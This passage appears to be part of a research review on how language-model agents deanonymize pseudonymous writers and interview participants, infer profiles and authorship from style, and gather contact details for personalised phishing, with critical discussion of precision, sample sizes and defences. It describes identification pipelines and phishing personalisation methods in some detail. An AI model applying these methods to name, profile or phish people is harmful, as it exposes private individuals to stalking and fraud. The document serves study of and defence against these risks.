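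How much people write matters at least as much. In a test that matched people's posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in smaller ones, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When most people cannot be found

In the tests so far, everyone the attacker looked for was there to be found, which real attackers can't count on. The owner of a pseudonymous account may have left no other trace online, in which case any name the attacker comes up with is wrong.

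Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of targets who can be found at all. The *false match rate* is the share of findable targets for whom the attacker gives a wrong name, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unfindable targets for whom the attacker gives any name. Then:

Precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + π × false match rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

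Suppose an attacker with a recall of 0.5, a false match rate of 0.02 and a false positive rate of 0.01 tries to name the owners of 10,000 accounts. If half of the owners are findable, the attacker names 2,500 people correctly and gives wrong names to 100 findable owners and 50 unfindable ones, so precision is 2,500 ÷ 2,650, or 94%. If only one owner in a hundred is findable, the attacker names 50 people correctly and gives wrong names to 2 findable owners and 99 unfindable ones. Precision falls to 50 ÷ 151, or 33%, even though the attacker's recall and error rates are the same.

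The Hacker News agent's 90% precision is a best case, because the test included only findable users. The agent gave wrong names to 7.4% of them. Its false positive rate for unfindable users is unknown, but if it also named someone for 7.4% of those users, and only one user in ten were findable, its precision would fall to about 47%.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but they expect error rates to carry over to ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about those accounts. Even if they are right, precision does not carry over, because it also depends on π.

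An attacker can respond by raising the confidence cutoff. In the test on split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues calculate that the method would still find about 9% of findable users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 were findable. This is weak evidence, because the result requires a false positive rate of about one in a million and the researchers had only about 5,000 unfindable targets to estimate it from. In effect, the cutoff was high enough that none of the 5,000 got a name. Zero errors in 5,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate precision would be around 1.5%. The method may work when findable people are that rare, but the test is too small to show whether it does.

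### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Researchers have also tried these methods on people who had not made their identities public. In December 2025 Anthropic launched a tool that uses its model Claude to conduct interviews. The company used it to interview 1,250 professionals about how they work with AI, and released the transcripts with some details redacted. Claude asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and its follow-up questions often drew out more detail. Such a description can identify a paper almost as well as its title.

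Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, first had a model pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each project and rated its confidence. It gave seven interviews the top rating. Li compared these transcripts with the publications and accepted the six matches in which the methods, timeline, team and jargon all agreed. The seventh project was apparently still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

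Li linked six interviews to publications. Some were theses, which have one author, so the link identifies the interviewee. A link to a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to a few people, though that may be enough for a colleague to work out who was interviewed.

Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because they contradicted the transcripts. By their count, this is 50% more matches than Li found. But the two teams chose their interviews differently and the numbers are small, so the comparison doesn't show that either agent was better.

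Ko and colleagues also confirmed six cases among the scientists. They counted a case only when it had several clues in the transcript and outside evidence for a specific person, not when the agent had only narrowed the list of candidates. In one case, the agent found a research philosophy on a scholar's public profile that nearly matched the interviewee's wording, then used the interviewee's role in the project to work out which author was speaking. None of the teams disclosed identities, so the three counts may overlap and could cover anywhere from 9 to 21 interviews.

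All three teams checked matches by reading the evidence, and none reports asking the participants. A careful reader can reject a poor match, but two people in a narrow field may fit the same description. Ko and colleagues could check more firmly in a separate test on ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, which had at most 12 possible users. From 30 conversations with explicit identifiers masked, a web-searching agent named one person, who was a member of the group. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad guess.

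#### What Anthropic replied

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release to suggest taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. By Li's account, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

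That reply addresses whether Anthropic had permission to publish, but it is less clear whether participants understood the risk. Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills, and some had described uses of AI that their institutions or journals might not allow. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses "consistent with the choices you make during a session". That gives participants more control, but they still have to judge how well de-identification would protect them.

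#### Searching all 1,250 interviews

The headline of Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) overstates the breach, since the professor, Li, found matches for 6 of the 125 interviews with scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) describes a later search of all 1,250 interviews in the collection. The agent's first pass gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of these it had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and in 3 it had found a business. The researchers repeated the search and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 interviews, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups.

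Repeating a search filters out lucky guesses, but not mistakes the model makes every time. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), a second paper from the group, counts 53 identifiable interviews. Its rule was looser in one respect, because it accepted a small set of people, such as a paper's authors, as a match. These agents could probably identify about 3 to 4% of the interviews in this collection, though better agents may find more, and so may the same agents once more of the participants' projects are published.

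### The same model with and without search

In an experiment missing from the earlier work, Wen and Li found 822 people who had introduced themselves and linked to pages about themselves on a Reddit forum where guests invite questions about their lives and jobs. For each person, a language model wrote an invented interview about AI at work, using real facts from those pages but hiding names, employers and titles. Human judges shown a mix of these and real Anthropic interviews could not tell them apart (49.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%).

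Without search, the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which anyone can download and run, named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, did so in only 2.8%. With search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash both reached 47–48%, which was between 1.7 and 3.2 times their scores without it and level with the best closed models in the test.

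Search made a bigger difference to high-confidence answers, the ones an attacker would act on. With search, Kimi K3 gave a high-confidence identification for 39.4% of interviews, compared with 12.3% without it. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 35.2% and 5.6%. Precision among these answers stayed above 93% with or without search, so both models apparently lowered their confidence when they lacked evidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash instead became more confident without search, and the precision of its most confident answers dropped from 99% to 55%.

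#### Memory

One objection to all this work is that the models may simply have memorized information about the people. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit posts are in most training data, but argue that memorization can't fully explain the results because more reasoning effort improved them. That argument is weak because extra effort made no real difference on Hacker News at 90% precision, and a model can also reason about things it has memorized.

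Wen and Li's search logs provide better evidence. In a little under half of Kimi K3's correct identifications, the model searched for the right name before any result could have supplied it. When the researchers reran these interviews without search, the model still got 81% right. In most of the remaining cases, the name appeared in a search result before the model searched for it, and without search the model got only 25% of these right. So for Kimi K3, search confirmed a name the model already suspected about as often as it turned up a new one. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning effort, found new names three to five times as often as they confirmed suspected ones.

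Models may also have memorized an unusual amount about the people in this test, more than half of whom were journalists, film-makers, company founders, professors or actors. A model has probably memorized less about someone with an ordinary job, so a larger share of any success should come from search. There may also be less for the search to find.

#### The search engine

Lermen and colleagues also worried that the search engine was opaque. Wen and Li gave every model the same search service and blocked results from the forum where they had found the people. The service is still opaque, but differences between the models' results can't come from using different search services.

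Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models named that person 91.2% of the time, but even the best set-up retrieved the right person for only 53.3% of interviews. The 91.2% is partly circular, because a model that already suspects the right person will search for the name and find it. Still, the difficulty on the open web is mostly finding the person, so a better search engine could make the same model noticeably more dangerous. The pattern was almost the reverse in Lermen and colleagues' database. On the split Reddit histories, the right account was among the 15 closest for about 80% of users, and the difficulty was choosing it and knowing when to trust the choice.

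#### Easy targets

The most serious objection, which Lermen and colleagues raise themselves, is that people who have put their identities online are easier to find than most. Agents named 67% of the Hacker News users and up to 48% of the people in the invented interviews, but only about 3% of the people in the real ones. This gap gives only a rough idea of the bias, because the models and counting rules differed, but it is too wide to treat 67% as the risk to a typical anonymous poster.

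Actors were harder to identify than professors, despite their fame. Across Wen and Li's set-ups, average recall for confident answers was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. Wen and Li suggest that this is because a professor's publications point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. The interviews may also explain part of the difference. Those with actors contained only 25% of the facts the researchers had collected, compared with 44% for journalists, presumably because film roles seldom come up in a conversation about AI at work.

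### Redacting and rewriting

The usual way to anonymise a transcript is to run software that masks names, places and organisations. Wen and Li tried this on 143 of their invented interviews in which at least one set-up had named the right person. After masking, at least one set-up still did so in 85.3% of them. The software changed less than half a percent of the text, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took.

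Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. But several of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person. False details could also lead an attacker to target a stranger. When models had the right person in their search results but didn't choose them, they named a specific wrong person four times out of five.

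Li and colleagues tested defences on 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified. Masking software left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model. Their own system uses a web-searching model to work out which details could identify the interviewee, then rewrites only those passages. It left 0 to 7 identifiable and kept 72–76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with about 96% for masking. A few of the 53 would probably have gone unidentified on a second attempt even with no defence, because they were chosen after a successful attack and agents search differently each time.

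Another defence is to instruct the model not to identify anyone. When Wen and Li did this, average success on the 143 interviews fell to 21.6%, the lowest rate with any defence they tried. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names, but the right person's name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the instruction out.

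For accounts that are already public, Lermen and colleagues think the best short-term measure is for platforms to limit bulk access to user data. This would slow an attacker who wants thousands of names, but it would do little to protect someone whose stalker is reading one account.

### Detailed profiles without a name

An attacker does not always need a name, and a model without web search can still compile a detailed profile. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that plan the work, fetch a user's posts, extract personal details and tidy up the result. Its only outside tool is the platform's own interface for reading posts.

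AutoProfiler drew about 86 attributes per person from the histories of 250 active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. More than half of the attributes concerned sensitive matters such as health, money or family. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. The system had rated 98% of these 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with all of those. This shows that the attributes fit the posts, but nobody could check whether they were true because the users were anonymous.

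Explicit identifiers made up only 0.2% of the attributes, but the rest could be enough to identify someone. Du and colleagues took the 10 users who looked most identifiable and entered their attributes into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender alone narrowed the search to a single profile. The researchers did this step themselves because they had left an automatic naming stage out of AutoProfiler, partly on ethical grounds. The case shows that a searchable directory can make it easy to get from a detailed profile to a name, but 10 hand-picked users are not enough to show how often this would work.

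Du and colleagues also report that AutoProfiler beats a single direct prompt on SynthPAI, the synthetic benchmark. With GPT-4, it got 95.4% of occupations and 80.6% of ages right, compared with 73.9% and 69.4% for the direct prompt. This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who found no gain from a multi-step workflow that brought in no outside facts. Different baselines may explain much of the disagreement. Averaged over the eight attributes, AutoProfiler scored 87.0% and Du and colleagues' direct prompt scored 77.9%, but Khan and colleagues' direct prompt scored 88.7% with the slightly newer GPT-4o. A multi-step workflow may mostly make up for a weaker prompt or model, at least on SynthPAI's short histories, which average 26 comments. Real accounts can be thirty times as long, and working through the posts in batches may help more there.

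In a final test, Du and colleagues masked the names, places and organisations in tweets by verified public figures, built a profile of each figure, and asked GPT-4 to identify the person. They told the model that the person was well known and had it answer from memory, without a search engine. GPT-4 named 92% of the figures correctly.

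## A model that names authors without any tools

GPT-4 could name famous people from their masked tweets without a search engine, but it may well have seen those tweets in training. Training on the text can't explain a result that the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in April 2026 in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave 125 words of an unpublished column about a television series to Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her as the most likely author. She had memory switched off and no personal details in her account. She got the same answer through the API, as did a friend on his computer.

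These checks were worth making because, in an early run described in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

Piper concedes that the topic of a draft political column considerably reduces the number of likely writers. But Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a 15-year-old college application essay and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly named other writers, although ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay.

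Other writers soon tried this with their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that to identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel, 1,132 words of a later science-fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother. Patrick Stevens, a much less prominent writer, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that the model named him from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move. He had hardly ever mentioned the sport in public, so he calls this a pure test of style. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each named him from three short unpublished passages, but not from any of four essay drafts from 2003.

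Attempts to repeat Stevens's test had mixed results, and the same person could succeed on most tries one day and few the next. The next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and failed to name some people whom Opus 4.7 had recognised. It still recognised others, including the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, who writes in *Pseudpocalypse* that the first 1,000 words of a draft were enough. As with photographs, a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

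### What the anecdotes leave out

Nobody knows how many people tried this. If 200 bloggers paste in a draft and five get their own names back, everyone else will probably hear only from the five. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills, who had blogged for more than ten years, reports giving Claude the full text of a published post and not getting the right name, even though the text accidentally included the blog's title.

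Few testers counted how often the model named the wrong person, but Järviniemi did in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. Given two sentences he had written to friends, the model named him in 12 of 30 runs. In one more it got his surname right but his first name wrong, and in the other 17 it named a better-known writer from the same country and online community. Similarly, when Piper tried Opus 4.7 with friends who publish little under their own names, it failed to name them but named other people in their circle, including Piper.

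Mills suspects that the model attributes writing by anyone in a niche to its best-known member. It would then identify that member correctly every time, even if it couldn't tell her writing from her friends'. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes identified Järviniemi, who is not the best-known member of his niche. When he shortened a 500-word text bit by bit, removing one characteristic sentence cut the correct answers from 6 in 12 to none.

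### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues ran the systematic test that had been missing in November 2026. They gave each model one text at a time, with no tools, candidate list or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. The texts were either private or newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Most of the texts were reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference: 15,136 of them, written by 3,342 researchers. The reviews were never public, and only a researcher who had co-chaired the conference's programme handled them.

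Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text. The table shows how often it was right.

| Texts | Writers | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | All | 55% |
| Reddit comments | All | 31% |
| Reddit comments | Over 500 posts in that forum in the past year | 69% |
| Reddit comments | 1–50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit comments | No posts | 2% |
| Stories | Over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads | 100% |
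| Stories | 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Stories | No Goodreads profile | 4% |

The 55% for conference reviewers is remarkable, but they publish as part of their work, so the rows with lower rates are a better guide to the risk for most people. Short texts are also harder to attribute than Piper's experience suggests. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author for only 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

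The model is more dangerous than these averages suggest, because its confidence scores help an attacker pick out the correct names. On the recent public texts, 27% of its answers were right. It put its confidence at 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who kept only those answers would still get about four fifths of the correct names.

As with the Hacker News agent, precision would fall if fewer of the targets could be found. About 3% of all answers reached this level of confidence but were wrong. If only 2.7% of writers were recognisable, instead of 27%, and the model made confident mistakes about everyone else at the same rate, only about a third of its confident answers would be right. The model may give fewer confident answers about obscure writers, so a third is probably too low, but 87% is too high for a random sample of the public.

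### The candidate list inside the model

*Stylometry*, or identifying authors by their style, is an old technique that usually needs a list of possible authors. As dynomight recounts, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace attributed 12 disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison in 1964 by counting common words such as "by" and "to". They only had to choose between Madison and Alexander Hamilton, and they had about 50 papers by each to compare.

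Dynomight estimates that writing contains about 106 bits of information about its author, far more than the 29 needed to single out one of the 490 million people in the English-speaking world. The estimate is mostly guesswork, since it assigns one bit to each of about 50 features of style. The larger problem for an attacker is that the bits are useless without other writing by the same person.

A large model can supply both the candidate authors and the samples of their writing, because its training data include much of what prolific writers have published. Developers don't need to train it to recognise these writers. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and that a good guess about who is writing makes the prediction easier. Memorisation, which is an objection to the results of Lermen and colleagues, is how the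 model identifies authors here.

Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they had each model rate its familiarity with people's names or usernames from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it would recognise than the accounts' recent activity was.

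Opus 5.5 could also imitate some of the users it recognised. The researchers gave it only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of 149 accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor recognised. The model evidently stores some kind of profile of these people, and deleting old posts does not remove it.

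More reasoning helps most with people the model knows slightly. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to roughly 40% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed at about 90%.

### Style or subject

A model may also recognise an author by what they write about rather than how they write. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave older open models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. With decoys from roughly the same field, the best model picked the right author 42% of the time. The 20 human researchers tested scored 11%, but picking at random would score 20%, so something was probably wrong with the human test and chance is the fairer baseline.

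With decoys from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.8 names and contained the author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched decoys, the shortlist grew to 2.8 names and contained the author about 51% of the time, slightly less often than 2.8 random names would. The model had apparently been matching people to topics, and these decoys' topics were too similar to the author's to tell them apart.

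Newer models can infer more about authorship from the text. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the topic. At least one was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract. When it read the full text and guessed the author, it was right for 76% of the papers. The researchers conclude that topic alone is not enough to identify an author. This holds for the keywords, but the title and abstract were enough for just over half the papers, and the full text contains much besides style, such as references to the authors' earlier work.

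Rewriting the texts comes closer to isolating the effect of style. The researchers had another model disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on a second set of private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Style seems to matter a lot in reviews and very little in papers, where the model can identify authors from their research.

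The models' explanations do not establish how they reach their guesses. Piper found that Claude and ChatGPT often gave nonsensical explanations for correct answers. Desai and colleagues used a model with web search to check the factual claims in other models' explanations, and it rated 96% of the claims as supported. But a claim about an author can be true without being the reason a model guessed that author.

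### When a tool is still needed

The model can't name people who have little public writing, so their names have to come from another source. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested this on news articles with GPT-4.1, an older model. Their agent first lists possible authors. It then measures features such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, and has the model use these measurements to compare the article with each candidate's work.

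The agent's list of 20 names included the true author for 1.2% of articles when it used web search and the model's own memory, and for 78.1% when it had a prepared database of journalists and their work. Its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles with the database and for none without it. Search engines can find pages by subject but can't easily search by writing style.

The database was built from different articles in the same collection as the test articles, and it left out only some of the authors. Few attackers would have such a good list, except perhaps an employer trying to find out which employee wrote an anonymous complaint. Rewriting also worked well against this agent. When Zhang and Zhang used the agent's own reasoning to decide what to change, the share of articles with the true author among its top three names fell from 15.6% to 1.2%.

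Active Reddit users are easier to recognise, but a correct answer gives only a username. That can link a throwaway account to someone's main one, which may be harmful in itself. Finding the person's legal name from there usually takes a search, unless they have already revealed it.

Tools also make an uncertain guess more useful. Given Järviniemi's two sentences, the model named him in 40% of runs. At that rate, five runs would name him at least once about 92% of the time, usually alongside the same better-known writer. Someone with a search engine would then only have to choose between two people, which is easy if the text mentions a job or a conference but hard if it offers only style. Kimi K3 often worked much like this in Wen and Li's experiment.

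A risk assessment that scores only the model's first answer would count most of Järviniemi's runs as failures. Checking whether the right name appears in any of several attempts would better measure the model's latent ability to infer names, and repeating the test with search would show how often an attacker could pick out the right one. How often the model answers also depends on the product used to run it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the API.

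## Collecting contact details and writing targeted emails

An attacker who has someone's name still needs a way to reach them and something to write. *Phishing* emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and *spear phishing* emails use details about the recipient to do it. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues tested how much tools help models find contact details and write these targeted emails. They ran the same models with no tools, with search, and with search plus navigation. With search, a model could query Google but saw only the short extracts on the results page. Navigation let it open the pages and follow links.

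The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the versions available in July 2024. They had to collect contact details, write social media posts in a named person's voice, and write phishing emails to particular people.

### Professors and their students

In the first task, the models were given only the names of ten leading universities and had to list the computer science professors at each one, then find their email addresses, phone numbers, offices and web pages. Gemini refused. With search and navigation, the average number of correct entries per type of detail rose from 175 to 497 for one of the other models and from 348 to 536 for the other. Search alone helped less, especially with offices and phone numbers, because Google's search snippets often mix up the details of several professors.

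With both tools, GPT-4o found 570 professors, with the right email address for 95.9% of them and the right phone number for 71.4%. Claude found 612, with the right email address for 94.6% and the right phone number for 62.4%. These percentages overstate how often a single answer was right, because Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a detail as found if any of the five answers was right. If the attempts were independent, a model that gave the right phone number 22% of the time would score 71%. The attempts probably resembled each other, which would mean the models were right more often than that, but an attacker would still have to work out which answer to believe. The paper's abstract calls the 95.9% "precision", which is misleading because wrong answers don't lower it.

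Claude found more correct names without tools than with them. Without tools, it listed 1,384 names of professors, of which 795 were correct, a precision of 57%. With both tools, it found only 612. Since there were at least 795 professors to find, its recall with tools was at most 77%. The longer list isn't obviously worse for an attacker, who loses very little by writing to a professor who doesn't exist. But without tools, Claude could supply far fewer of the contact details an attacker needs to make use of the names.

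In a much harder test, Kim and colleagues picked 50 of the professors and asked the models for the names of their current students. With navigation, GPT-4o's precision and recall were both 99%, and Claude's were both above 90%. Without it, neither measure exceeded 28% for GPT-4o or 50% for Claude. A model may have memorised details about a well-known professor, but a doctoral student's name often appears only on a lab's web page, a click or two away from any search result. Claude missed the student list on 10% of the professors' sites because it followed only clearly labelled links, while GPT-4o also tried links with unclear labels.

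### Posts in a professor's voice

For the second task, the models wrote posts in the names of 50 professors. Each post either recommended research on AI or claimed that language models are highly secure against misuse. The same three models, now with web search, then judged whether the professor had written each post. The table shows the share of posts that a majority of the models judged authentic.

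| Writer and claim | No tools | Search | Search and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AI research | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, security | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude, AI research | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude, security | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini, AI research | 22.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini, security | 6.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

GPT-4o's scores in the first row correspond to 37, 44 and 46 posts out of 49, so navigation added only two posts to the total reached with search. The gains were larger for the security claim. That claim is unusual for a computer scientist to make, so it presumably needs more supporting detail to be believable.

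The larger problem is that a post could score higher without sounding more like the professor. Kim and colleagues asked the judges to use facts about the professor, such as the person's job and interests, which the judges could look up. A writer with search can put more correct facts into a post, so its score will rise almost automatically. Human reviewers agreed with the model judges on more than 90% of a sample, but they followed the same instructions. The test also included no genuine posts, so nobody knows how often the judges would have accepted one.

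### A survey about emails nobody received

For the third task, 60 people, just over half of them academic researchers, gave their work email addresses. The models wrote seven emails for each person. Participants read them in an online survey, not in their inboxes, and said what they would do. The survey left out emails written with navigation because they had done about as well as those written with search in two pilot studies.

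When Claude had no tools, 13 of the 60 people (21.7%) said they would click the link in its general-purpose email. When it had search, 16 (26.7%) said they would. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 6 (10%) to 12 (20%).

In the comparisons that isolate search, it raised the share of participants who said they would click by 5 percentage points for Claude and 10 for GPT-4o. The abstract says agents "boosted click rate" by 46.67%, but the body of the paper shows that this is wrong. That figure is the highest share of participants who said they would click on any of the seven emails. Claude wrote that email with search, and its sender was from outside the recipient's institution. Kim and colleagues did not test a version of it written without search, so the figure can't measure what search added.

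Even these gains are uncertain. Claude's three extra clicks could easily be chance. GPT-4o's six are stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many people would have clicked only on the version without search, which the paper does not report. Search had a clearer effect on how suspicious Claude's emails looked. With search, the share of participants certain that the email was phishing fell from 48% to 25% for Claude but barely changed for GPT-4o.

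Search also helps only if there is information about the person to find. Up to 41% of the non-academics said that nothing in a search-based email matched them, compared with at most 12% of the academics.

Kim and colleagues suggest that search may make AI emails as effective as human ones. They cite *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a trial with about 9,000 university employees in which, they say, 26.6% of recipients clicked on human-written emails and 16.7% on AI-written ones. That trial measured real clicks, however, and people in a survey may be more or less careful than they are at work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

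### What has changed since July 2024

The results without tools are probably the most dated. Desai and colleagues' experiments with Claude Fable 5.2 showed that newer models can recognise many more people unaided, so a current model would probably list more professors from memory and invent fewer. It would still miss anyone who joined a lab after its training ended, so the gap for students has probably narrowed less.

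The search-only level is also less realistic now that agents commonly open the pages they find. The emails are presumably better written now too, but a survey of people who know they are judging emails is a poor way to find out how much the improvement matters.

### Emails that people did receive

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

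- The control group got an existing spam email, adapted so that email providers would accept it, and 12% clicked.
- The second group got an email by human experts, and 54% clicked.
- The third group got emails from an AI tool that researched each person and wrote to them without help, and 54% clicked.
- The fourth group got emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes corrected its work, and 56% clicked.

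These figures are probably too low for people who read their email, since only 60 of the 101 clicked a link or claimed their reward within a week. The AI tool clearly did better than the spam, but it is less certain that it matched the experts, because with groups this small the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way.

GPT-4o researched the participants using search and a simple browser. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of them. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which helped the tool tell apart people with the same name. It therefore avoided most of the difficulty that Lermen and colleagues' agent faced in working out who someone was.

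The experts in the trial wrote one email about interdisciplinary research jobs and sent it to their whole group, without researching anyone individually. It did as well as the emails that the AI had tailored to each person. For a group with an obvious shared interest, one well-chosen email may be enough. Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect this approach to work less well on larger and more varied groups.

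### Finding facts or writing well

Heiding and colleagues' trial can't separate the effect of an email's facts from the effect of its writing, because the control email differed from the AI emails in both. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has the same problem. Its participants found AI emails based on public social media data less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the real ones may simply have been badly written.

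Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, provide much better evidence. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For some employees, small open models started with the person's email address, collected facts from the web and wrote a personalised email. The other employees got one of two generic emails, one written by AI and one by a human.

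The paper's main claim is that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate, multiplying it by 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4. The 2.74 figure is too high because it includes emails personalised by a human as well as those personalised by AI. It is also too high because about 85% of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked on those emails less often than people with public information did.

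A fairer comparison uses only people with public information, whom the researchers randomly assigned to the different emails. The table shows how many of them clicked, out of those whose email arrived.

| Writer | Generic email | Personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Human | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

In AI-written emails, personal facts raised the click rate by about half. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen. The AI's personalised emails had 1.8 times the click rate of the two generic emails taken together, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

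Facts helped the human writer far more than they helped the AI. The writer, a senior security researcher, had access to the same information as the AI and spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Part of the fivefold gain may be due to a weak generic email, a password notice much like those in the university's earlier training. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two personalised emails, where the human got more than twice as many clicks as the AI, presumably by making better choices about which facts to use and what to offer.

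Better models may close much of this gap. Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, and they got better profiles when they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers. Their results probably underestimate what AI can do, especially since the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

#### More facts are not always better

Czybik and colleagues also split the people with public information into three groups by the length of their AI-written profile. In the groups with short and medium profiles, about 12–13% clicked on the personalised emails, roughly twice the rate for generic ones. In the group with the longest profiles, only 6.3% clicked, compared with 5.5% for generic emails. The AI's emails to this group were vaguer because they reused fewer details from the profiles. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers who know about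 their work.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4o write simulated phishing emails to 180 American workers, varying only the facts it was given about them. The workers knew the emails were simulated and said how they would respond. They said they would click 31.9% of the time when the model had only their place of work, and 36.4% when it also had their name and job title. Adding their job duties made no further difference. When the model also had a coworker's name and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%.

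Mentioning the coworker may account for most of that last step. GPT-4o mentioned the coworker in 300 of the 358 emails for which it had the name, and participants chose to click on 47.3% of those 300. By subtraction, they chose to click on about 21% of the other 58. GPT-4o decided which emails would mention the coworker, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

The participants had supplied all these facts themselves, so the emails contained few of the mistakes that a web search would introduce. A search may also fail to find a person's coworker and current project, which seem to be the most persuasive facts. Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious. One doubted an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job.

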